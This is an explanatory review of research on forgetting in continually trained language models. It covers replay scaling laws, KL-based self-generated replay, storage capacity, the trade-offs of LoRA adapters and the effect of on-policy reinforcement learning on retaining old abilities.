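In 2025, researchers at Apple worked out how forgetting depends on the size of the model, the amount of new text and the share of replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on twelve kinds of text. For each kind, they fitted the results of 125 runs with the formula

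L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E

Both losses are measured on the original pretraining text. D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants that vary with the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the model. Replay has the same effect as extra parameters, because it multiplies N by 1 + Bp.

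One of their twelve datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, which is about as close to office work as public data gets. For these, α is 0.46, β is 0.19, A is 51, B is 1,560 and E is 0.05. The busy user in the earlier worked example supplied 25 million tokens in a year, which is within the range that Bethune and colleagues tested. For that amount of text, the formula gives these increases in the old loss, in nats:

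| | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, 41 million parameters | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Emails, 1.27 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics problems, 41 million parameters | 1.69 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics problems, 1.27 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.06 |

For emails, 1 + Bp is 16.6 at 1 percent replay, so the replay protects the model as well as making it about 17 times larger would. For the mathematics problems, which look much less like ordinary web text, 1 + Bp is 92. The constant E makes up most of what remains in the right-hand column. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to their learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the final fine adjustment.

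These runs replayed very little old text. In one run with 1 percent replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 replayed tokens when it reached its best score on the new text. But 1 percent replay protected the models only partly, and the smallest ones trained on scientific papers still lost up to 80 percent of the progress they had made in pretraining.

Bethune and colleagues recommend 1 percent replay as a rule of thumb, but larger updates need more. The German run, which used thousands of times as much new text, still showed 0.66 nats of forgetting with 1 percent replay.

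Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *Replay on Demand*, training models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on about 12 billion tokens each. Each cell in the table gives two results of training on German, the first without replay and the second with 32 percent replay.

| | Rise in loss on general text | Benchmark points lost | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 → 0.019 | 10.8 → 3.9 | 1.793 → 1.807 |
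| Nemotron-30B | 0.437 → 0.130 | 5.0 → 2.3 | 1.812 → 1.818 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.483 → 0.027 | 9.1 → 4.4 | 1.777 → 1.753 |

Replay removed 70 to 95 percent of the rise in loss but only 52 to 64 percent of the drop in benchmark scores, so a developer who watches only the loss will underestimate how much a model has forgotten. One reason for the gap is that Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nvidia's data instead. A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar text by learning that text, without staying close to what it was before. But this can't be the only reason, because Nemotron is Nvidia's own model and it still lost nearly half as many benchmark points with replay as without. Thede and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences in the table mean little.

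They also found a better way to spend the replay budget. A fixed share of replay goes partly to material that the model was never going to forget, a problem that Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, address with a schedule borrowed from flashcard software. Thede and colleagues instead give every candidate text a score:

- for new text, the model's current loss minus the loss of a specialist already trained on the new data
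- for old text, the model's current loss minus the loss of the original model

The first score measures how much is left to learn, and the second how much the model has forgotten. At each step, the model trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidates. At the start it has forgotten nothing, so it trains on hardly any old text, but by the end old text makes up 19 to 32 percent of each batch. When Nemotron-12B trained on legal text, the rise in loss was 0.071 nats with this method and 0.125 nats with a fixed 10 percent of replay that taught the model equally well.

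### Letting the model write its own replay text

Replay seems to require the original training data, which companies often keep secret. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek and colleagues avoid this by having the model generate the replay text itself. They train on the sum of two losses:

L_total = L_downstream + λ L_replay

L_downstream is the next-token loss on the new data. L_replay measures how far the model has moved on old material, and λ sets its weight. L_replay can be either the next-token loss on old text or the KL divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's.

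If the old model writes the replay text, the two choices come to the same thing on average. Call the old model π and the new one θ, and let x be a piece of text that π has generated. Then

KL(π‖θ) = E[log π(x) − log θ(x)] = constant + E[−log θ(x)]

where E is the average over texts written by π. The term log π(x) depends only on the old model, so training cannot change it. What remains, −log θ(x), is the new model's ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text. Lowering that loss therefore pulls the new model's predictions back toward the old model's, without any stored data.

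For example, suppose the old model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new model gives each 0.5. The new model's average loss on words sampled from the old one is 0.693 nats. The lowest possible loss is 0.500 nats, which the new model reaches only if it returns to 0.8 and 0.2. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the KL divergence.

Marek and colleagues first tried this on a toy model with 2 million parameters. It learned four tasks in turn on three-digit numbers: adding them, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. In another version, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had the copy generate examples of the old tasks. Mixing these examples into the new task's training data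 eliminated the forgetting.

The second test used real text. A model with 205 million parameters was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then trained repeatedly on 10 million tokens of mathematics, with λ set to 10. The KL penalty prevented most of the forgetting, and it worked equally well with stored text and with text the model had written. Using the next-token loss for replay instead was only slightly worse.

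The third test came closest to a commercial product. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When they gave it only the marker that opens a document, it wrote text like its original pretraining data, such as medical abstracts, fairy tales and Python code. This could have been difficult, because a chat model normally responds to a user rather than producing a representative sample of what it knows.

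Training on Verilog alone lowered the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty prevented nearly all of this decline, whether it was applied to the model's own text or to text from the training data of OLMo 3, a different open model. But with the ordinary next-token loss on the OLMo text, the model forgot more than it did without replay. The researchers think this taught the model a second new body of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. Thede and colleagues had the same difficulty with substitute data for Qwen.

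Self-generated replay makes forgetting much easier to prevent, but it best protects what the model writes often. If only one sampled document in a million involves some skill, a small sample probably won't contain it. The chat model's samples looked like web documents, not conversations, and the three knowledge tests did not measure whether it still refused harmful requests as before. Over a long series of updates, each model would also learn from samples of the previous one, so rare knowledge might gradually be lost, though four tasks are too few to show whether this happens.

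### When the weights are full

Replay cannot help a model that has no storage capacity left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They compared models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, with models pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter.

A model with 6 million parameters can store 12 to 24 million bits. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains on 120 million tokens, so it can store 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. At 17,000 tokens per parameter, it trains on about 100 billion tokens and can store one bit for every 4,250 to 8,500 tokens.

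Suppose every hundred tokens contain one bit worth keeping. (The real figure is unknown and would fall as the text began to repeat itself.) The first model would then have 0.2 bits to store per parameter, at most a tenth of its capacity, while the second would have 170 bits per parameter, more than 40 times its capacity.

The experiments are consistent with this. When the researchers trained both models on Spanish with a KL penalty on changes to their English, the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The overtrained model could improve at one only by getting worse at the other. Every model they tried reached the target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or overtrained models still hadn't reached that loss after 100 passes through the data.

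For models in use, it matters how full they already are and how much the updates add. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is between the two cases. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 to 4 trillion bits. By the generous estimates in the earlier example, a year of one user's text contains at most 75 million bits, less than 0.004 percent of that capacity. A year of text from an organisation of 1,000 people would take up 2 to 4 percent. The service with a million users would produce 75 trillion bits, or 19 to 38 times the model's capacity, though much of this would be repetition or not worth storing.

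Capacity therefore limits how much a model can know at one time, and replay does not remove that limit. It is most likely to matter for small models with very long pretraining and for large models that learn from everyone. But it does not limit how far a model can drift from the tested version. A full model can still replace its knowledge of French poetry with knowledge of network security. If the operator sets λ low or leaves replay out, a full model may change more than one with spare capacity, because everything it learns displaces something else. A developer can also raise the limit by moving to a larger model.

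The experiments used mostly very small models, and Marek and colleagues judged capacity from size and pretraining loss without measuring how much information the weights contained. They found that replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did, so capacity is probably not what limits most models today.

### What replay costs

If replay makes up a share α of each batch and the developer still wants to use all the new data, total training grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). The factor is 1.05 for 5 percent replay, 1.33 for 25 percent and 2 for 50 percent. Storage hardly matters, because the old text can stay on ordinary disks.

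Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, asked whether the extra computation for replay would be better used to train a larger model. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each, and continued one model through Arabic and Japanese. Replay of 25 percent was a better use of computation than a larger model, but increasing replay from 25 to 50 percent was not.

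Replay's effect on new learning depends on whether it replaces new text. Abbes and colleagues added replay as extra computation, and models with more replay learned each new language better than models of the same size with less. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, replay took the place of new text. With 50 percent replay, the small model was trained on only half of the German data and ended with a loss of 1.22 instead of 1.11. But smaller shares of replay raised its loss very little.

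When new data is scarce, replay can also help a model learn more from it. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, kept the total number of training steps fixed and mixed general web text into training on a small specialised dataset. With the best mixture, the model learned as much as it would have from ordinary training on 1.87 times as many instruction examples, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. For a copy that learns from one user or one company, replay would therefore both reduce forgetting and make better use of limited data.

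Replay can save computation too. In the English and Spanish tests, Marek and colleagues found that it let a model train at a high learning rate without much forgetting, so it reached the target in far fewer steps. Choosing the replay text carefully takes more computation. The method in *Replay on Demand* reads two candidates for every text it trains on. Reading a text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so this adds about two-thirds to the run's computation, and the developer also has to train the specialist first. Thede and colleagues reduced the extra computation by using a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the data for a 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model then forgot roughly as little as it did with 32 percent fixed replay.

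Abbes and colleagues combined replay with Reptile, a method that makes successive updates conflict less and requires little extra compute. Reptile trains the model for 500 batches, then moves the weights only a tenth of the way from their starting values to their final ones. To a first approximation, this favours weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, so that learning from one batch helps with the others instead of interfering. With Reptile and 50 percent replay, the five-language model ended up slightly better at the earlier languages, on average, than it had been just after learning them.

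Five languages is still a short sequence. If the replay share stays fixed and the developer samples evenly from all past training data, each earlier batch gets a smaller share as the history grows. With 25 percent replay and a hundred equal earlier batches, each would make up a quarter of a percent of training. That might be enough to retain related material, but these experiments are too short to test it.

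### Does the success of multi-stage training settle the matter?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that developers could not train models in successive stages, from general text to reinforcement learning, if interference were severe. He thinks these pipelines work mainly because of scale, since the gradients of different tasks overlap less in wider networks. He adds that pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, but accepts that large models still have some interference.

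The results with DeepSeek-V2 and the 10-billion-parameter model support this argument, which rules out the idea that any large update ruins a modern model. But developers build protection into these stages. They bridge abrupt changes with intermediate data, mix in old text, and often penalise KL divergence from the starting model during reinforcement learning. Their success therefore shows that training works with these protections, but not that interference is mild. Developers can also repeat a stage that goes badly, and the public sees only the models that turned out well. Finally, a pipeline can succeed even if the model loses abilities that nobody tested or wanted.

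User data is less convenient because it comes in small pieces, in whatever order people happen to work, and nobody has chosen it to balance what came before. O'Neill and colleagues damaged a model's general abilities by training it on twenty invented facts, and their experiment resembled user data more closely than a pipeline does. Ibrahim and colleagues also got poor results when they trained a model on SlimPajama one source at a time, and they advise developers to mix the sources.

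An operator can deal with most of this by collecting the stream into large batches, adding old text and testing the result before release. Cursor already does the batching and testing for Composer. An operator who does all three has little reason to expect forgetting to cancel what the model learns.

Testing is the hardest part to keep up. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report the views of 23 researchers who met at an October 2025 seminar on continual learning in large models. The participants thought that a full evaluation can easily cost more than the fine-tuning it is meant to check, and that existing benchmarks cover only a small part of what such models can do. A team that updates its model every few hours will therefore run only a short list of tests, and replay will protect abilities outside that list only if the old text happens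 to exercise them.

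## Do low-rank adapters keep a model able to learn?

Replay protects a model's old abilities by training on old text again, whereas a low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the old weights and adds a small trainable part. Adapters may help a continually trained model forget less and stay able to learn. Researchers have tested the first benefit many times but have hardly tested the second.

### A thin addition to a large matrix

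Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with

W' = W + (α/r) BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α sets the scale of the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, the parameter counts are:

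- W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- A: 16 × 4,096 = 65,536
- B: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536

The adapter therefore has 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.78 percent as many as W. B normally starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behaviour until training begins.

The restriction arises because A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B computes a correction to all 4,096 outputs from only those 16. Two inputs that A reduces to the same 16 numbers get the same correction, and an input that A reduces to zeros gets none. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction because it trains all of W.

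But a low rank limits only the number of directions in which the weight matrix can change, not the size of the change, so even a rank-1 correction can be very large and cause a lot of forgetting. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) shows, for a simplified linear classifier, that forgetting grows with the adapter's size relative to the pretrained weights.

### Three ways to use adapters over time

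The simplest way to keep learning is to keep training one adapter. The rank of the total change to each weight matrix then never exceeds the adapter's rank, and removing the adapter restores the tested model exactly. But new tasks can overwrite old ones within the adapter, as in any other set of weights. *C-LoRA* (2025), a paper on image models, notes that a single adapter forgets rapidly over a series of tasks even when it has enough capacity. The adapter's ability to learn could also decline, since every update changes the same two matrices, A and B.

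An operator can instead merge each finished adapter into the weights and start a fresh one for the next task. Leaving out the scale factor, the matrix after T tasks is

W_T = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_T A_T

Each merged adapter adds an update of rank 16, so after T merges the total change can have a rank of up to 16T. After 256 merges, which would take under nine months at one a day, it can reach 4,096, the highest rank this matrix allows. Merging therefore puts no lasting cap on drift. Each adapter starts fresh, but it is trained on top of weights that all the earlier ones have changed, so forgetting and plasticity loss can both build up in those weights.

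If the operator keeps the adapters separate and loads one at a time onto the frozen weights, changes don't accumulate across tasks. Learning a new task can't damage an old one, and the thousandth adapter starts from the same weights as the first. Each version in use is only one adapter away from the tested model. But the collection grows with every task, software has to choose the right adapter, and what one adapter learns doesn't help the others. *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters for different tasks overlap a good deal, so an earlier adapter can often serve a later task. The paper's method decides during training whether to reuse existing adapters or add a new one, and it needed 20 to 70 percent fewer active adapters with no loss of performance.

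The protection disappears once the adapters are used together. Some methods add up all the adapters because they don't know which task a request belongs to, and *Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out that irrelevant adapters can then harm earlier tasks. Adding up the adapters is mathematically the same as merging them. In the experiment with twenty invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy on earlier facts when they merged the adapters (45.6 percent) as when they stored them separately but kept them all switched on (44.4 percent).

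### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on two demanding subjects, code and mathematics. They trained Llama 2 7B on each subject, either by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or with up to 16 passes through a much smaller set of questions and answers. They used adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

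They measured learning by having the models write short Python programs or solve school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting by averaging the scores on three tests of common sense and school science. Higher is better in every column of the table.

| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, best adapter | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
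| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages, 14.7 billion tokens, partly repeated | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Coding questions, 73 million tokens | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The adapters have rank 256, except for the one that scored 50.9, which has rank 64. The scores for new skills are each method's best, while those for old abilities mostly come from the end of long runs, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model.

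The adapters learned much less than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best one had learned about as much as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. On the smaller sets of questions, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Adapters preserved old abilities much better when the model learned code, but only slightly better when it learned mathematics. When Biderman and colleagues compared models that had learned equally well, the ones with adapters forgot less after learning code, but the fully fine-tuned ones forgot less after learning mathematics.

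They also found that after full fine-tuning on only 250 million tokens of code, capturing 90 percent of the change in the weights took a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, and that this rank grew with further training. This shows that full fine-tuning doesn't find a low-rank solution, though one may still exist.

In general, adapters with a higher rank learn more but also forget more. *DATA* (2025) reports this for Llama 2 7B on a series of tasks, and *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives it for a simplified model. Changing the rank therefore shifts the balance between stability and plasticity but doesn't remove the conflict between them.

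### When does an adapter run out of room?

In 2025, Thinking Machines tested when adapters match full fine-tuning. It varied the rank from 1 to 512, searched for the best learning rate each time, and measured loss instead of test scores. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up for a while and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind.

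They found that to match full fine-tuning, an adapter has to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and have enough parameters to store the information it needs to learn. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters with about the same number of parameters on the feed-forward layers. With very large batches, adapters of any rank did worse than full fine-tuning.

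A rough estimate illustrates the second condition. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the earlier estimates, it could store about 1.3 billion bits. Thinking Machines suggests that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. At that rate, the 20 billion tokens of code in Biderman and colleagues' experiment contain roughly 20 billion bits, far more than the adapter could store, while their coding questions contain only about 73 million. This matches their results, in which adapters fell short on the code but caught up on the questions. But a rank-64 adapter also had room for the questions, and it still scored only 41.7 percent after four passes, so capacity isn't the only thing that matters.

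The same count applies to the earlier example of a busy user and an organisation of 1,000 people. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters and can store about 88 million bits. That is just enough for a year of the user's text, at most 75 million bits by the earlier estimate. The organisation's text is 75 billion bits, more than 50 times what a rank-256 adapter could store.

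Feedback needs much less adapter capacity. Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, while one user's verdicts for a year contain 12,500 bits.

An adapter therefore limits how much new knowledge a model can take in from a large body of text, but hardly limits how far rewards can redirect abilities the model already has. Transformer's comparison of adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook is half right. Notes have too little room for a motorcycle repair manual, but a single note can change how the cook prepares every dish.

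### Is the protection due to rank or learning rate?

Thinking Machines and Biderman et al. both report that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports a similar ratio for Qwen2.5 trained on German, where full fine-tuning behaved like an adapter with a learning rate about eight times higher. At the same learning rate, an adapter therefore usually changes the model much less, and the model may forget less for that reason alone.

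Liu, Wang and Zhang (*Optimizer-Model Consistency*, 2026) tested this by comparing the methods across a range of learning rates and at many points during training. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small older model, for every adapter-trained version there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off when they trained Llama 2 7B on the same mathematics questions Biderman and colleagues had used. This held when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining.

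The two studies are compatible. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned best, they also found that adapters learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less when the learning rate is lowered. An operator can therefore get much of an adapter's protection against forgetting by lowering the learning rate instead, and adapters don't guarantee that protection.

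Other comparisons support this reading:

- In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* found that adapters forgot about as much as full fine-tuning when they learned as much. After training on medical exam questions, the model got 50 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong with an adapter, and 46 percent with full fine-tuning.
- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five related methods. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the other three it forgot most, in a run with an unusually high learning rate.
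- Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested nine supposedly improved versions of LoRA, and once they had tuned the learning rates, all of them came within 1 to 2 percent of the original.

Contrary to the usual pattern, *Forgetting in Language Models* found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 205 million parameters. Every method used the same low learning rate, which probably explains why the adapter learned so little, but not why it forgot more. Each model trained for several passes with early stopping, so the adapter may have forgotten more because it went through the data more times, but the paper didn't test this.

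Forgetting also depends on which layers the adapter covers. LoRA normally leaves the output table frozen. Han and colleagues found that when they trained on Korean text, training the table along with the adapter increased forgetting 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another.

### What builds up when adapters merge

Merging can reverse the adapter's advantage. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the reason in the structure of the weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

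W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern maps one input direction v to one output direction u with strength σ. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the matrix's existing strong patterns. LoRA often added intruder dimensions, the researchers' term for strong new patterns that resemble none of the old ones.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics questions, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1 percent. Weakening an old pattern of similar strength made forgetting worse.

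After a single task, models trained with adapters in this study still forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even at equal accuracy, unless the learning rate was high. But Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks in a row, merging a new adapter into the model after each. Each task added new intruders. The adapter-trained models lost their earlier skills much faster than the fully fine-tuned one, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. The researchers recommend keeping adapters separate rather than merging them.

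An experiment with BERT, a similar model, seems to show the opposite. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning over a series of tasks, and only 0.6 percent with LoRA. But the final average accuracy was 64.5 percent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 percent with LoRA. The LoRA model forgot almost nothing and still had lower final accuracy, so it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment, both methods learned the first task equally well, so the LoRA models had as much accuracy to lose as the fully fine-tuned ones.

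Keeping adapters orthogonal did not clearly improve retention in O'Neill and colleagues' test, but their adapters barely overlapped anyway. The adapters Dieudonné and colleagues studied did overlap, perhaps because each had learned a whole task instead of one invented fact.

### Is there direct evidence about plasticity?

There is very little direct evidence that low-rank adapters keep a model able to learn, and the claim rests mostly on evidence about forgetting. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained all of their models' weights, and nobody seems to have run a probe like their Vietnamese test on a language model that had merged hundreds of adapters.

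When separate adapters are trained on frozen weights, earlier adapters can't reduce the model's ability to learn. No experiment is needed to show this, because each new adapter is trained on the same weights the developer released. The open question is whether the model stays able to learn when adapters are merged or when one adapter keeps training.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *KeepLoRA*. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eleven image-classification tasks in turn. For each task, they compared the model's accuracy right after learning it in the sequence with its accuracy when trained on that task alone. Because they tested the model immediately, forgetting of that task could not affect the result. Ordinary LoRA was less accurate in the sequence than alone, so earlier training had made later learning less effective, as premise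 (2) predicts.

Their own method lost less accuracy. Before it trains an adapter, it takes the gradient G for the new task and removes the parts that would disturb what the model already knows:

Ĝ = G − W_p W_pᵀ G − M Mᵀ G

The columns of W_p are the strongest directions in the pretrained weights, and those of M are the main directions the model used for earlier tasks. Each new task can add directions to M. A matrix with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, so if tasks kept adding new ones, this protection against forgetting would eventually shrink Ĝ to zero and leave the model unable to learn. The overlap that Dieudonné and colleagues found suggests that related tasks would use up the space slowly, but eleven tasks are too few to estimate the rate. The study also didn't measure the same drop for full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether ordinary adapters preserve plasticity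 better than training all the weights.

In a longer test with more encouraging results, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train large models on one task after another, without replay. The models control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At the end of training, their average success rates on the three main groups of tasks were 81, 93 and 90 percent, and forgetting stayed below 2 percentage points. The models also retained their skills well when trained on a series of 30 tasks.

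One of their comparisons is a rough test of plasticity. In it, each task got its own new parameters, so no task could affect another, and the final scores were 80, 92 and 88 percent. Training through the sequence therefore did at least as well as starting fresh on each task. Some methods designed to prevent forgetting did worse. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached only 66 percent on the first group, and there was hardly any forgetting to prevent.

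When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights without LoRA, success on that group fell from 57 percent before training to 7 percent. Training with a rank-512 adapter caused hardly more forgetting than training with the usual rank-32 one, even though the larger adapter's changes had nearly as high a rank on average as those of full fine-tuning, so low rank does not explain why LoRA protected the model. The researchers point out that full fine-tuning changed some layers far more than others. Its changes were also about ten times larger overall, by a standard measure of a matrix's size, as one would expect if the learning rate was too high for full fine-tuning.

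Thirty tasks is also a short series for a model with 7 billion parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' largest model, which was much smaller and had no adapter, started losing plasticity only after more than a hundred blocks of text. The robot models may have stayed able to learn because their training was too short to cause plasticity loss, even without an adapter.

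## Does training on the model's own outputs reduce forgetting?

The robot models in *Simple Recipe Works* forgot little over a series of tasks, and low rank did not explain why. The models were also trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts at the tasks, instead of copying demonstrations, and several research groups think this protects old abilities. It can't be enough by itself, because the same reinforcement learning ruined the robot model when it changed all the weights. But if training on a model's own attempts protects old abilities more widely, it removes much of the forgetting that the argument for limited drift relies on.

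### Copying answers or practising

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that a person or another model has supplied. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to an answer y, the loss is

L_supervised = −E[log π(y)], averaged over the supplied answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The loss is

L_reinforcement = −E[A(y) log π(y)], averaged over the model's own answers

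The advantage, A(y), is positive if the answer scored better than the model's other answers to the same question and negative if it scored worse. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model answer each question many times and compares their scores.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. It trains on the current model's own answers (on-policy data), as Cursor's updates to Composer do. It also makes bad answers less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning only makes the supplied answers more likely.

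### Forgetting follows the KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two kinds of training on four tasks in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and call software tools, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They ran each method with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between performing well on the new task and keeping older abilities.

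With GRPO, the language models' scores on six older tests hardly changed as they got better at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, old scores fell as new ones rose, most steeply for mathematics. The GRPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so such a penalty does not explain why the old scores held. The trade-off was the same when the researchers repeated the supervised chemistry runs with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

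The researchers needed far more training runs to find out what determines forgetting than were practical with language models, so they built a small test. A network learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, then continued training on the digits alone. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could reach full accuracy in many ways. The researchers measured forgetting on the clothes and saved about 500 versions of the network for each training method.

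The KL divergence between the starting network and the trained one, measured on the digits, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both kinds of training. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting using only data from the new task, though less precisely in a language model than in the small network.

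Two further tests suggest that the link is more than a correlation, and that forgetting depends more on the answers a network learns than on the training algorithm. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the mix of correct answers for each picture that was closest to what the network already gave, and used it for supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

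They also tested whether the benefit came from training on the model's own answers or from penalizing bad ones. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad answers from other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own answers.

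They do not know why a larger shift on the new task should harm old ones. But in the small network, the training steps that increased the KL divergence most tended to point in a direction that raised the loss on clothes. The gradients of the two tasks tended to conflict on these steps, meaning that the dot product that governs forgetting was negative.

### Three possible answers

An example shows why training a model on its own outputs tends to keep it close to where it started. Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The starting model answers A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1 and C with 0.4, so it is right 60 percent of the time.

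One way to reach full accuracy is to drop C and keep A and B in their old proportion of five to one. The probabilities become 0.833 and 0.167, and the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is

0.833 ln(0.833/0.5) + 0.167 ln(0.167/0.1) = 0.51 nats

Another way is to imitate demonstrations that always answer B. The divergence is then ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, four and a half times as much for the same accuracy. Demonstrations that always answer A would give ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. How far imitation moves the model therefore depends on which answers the demonstrations give.

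These figures are averages over the new model's answers. The forgetting law uses an average over the old model's answers. By that measure, the divergence is infinite if C's probability drops to zero. If both models give C a probability of 1 percent and the imitator also gives A 1 percent, the divergences are 1.18 and 3.20 nats, so the ranking is the same.

*RL's Razor* includes a proof that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the fully accurate model with the smallest divergence from the start. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers exactly, which small gradient steps do not do. Consider a model with two correct answers, A and B, that gives A five times as often as B. If each answer has its own score and training follows the exact gradient, the first step raises A's score five times as much as B's. By the time accuracy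 reaches 99 percent, A has about 96 percent of the probability and B has 3. The model has nearly stopped giving B, even though it is still close to its start (0.56 nats).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. On-policy training towards a target that includes both barely disturbs the old behaviour if the two behaviours are very different. This requires a target that includes the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone might not provide.

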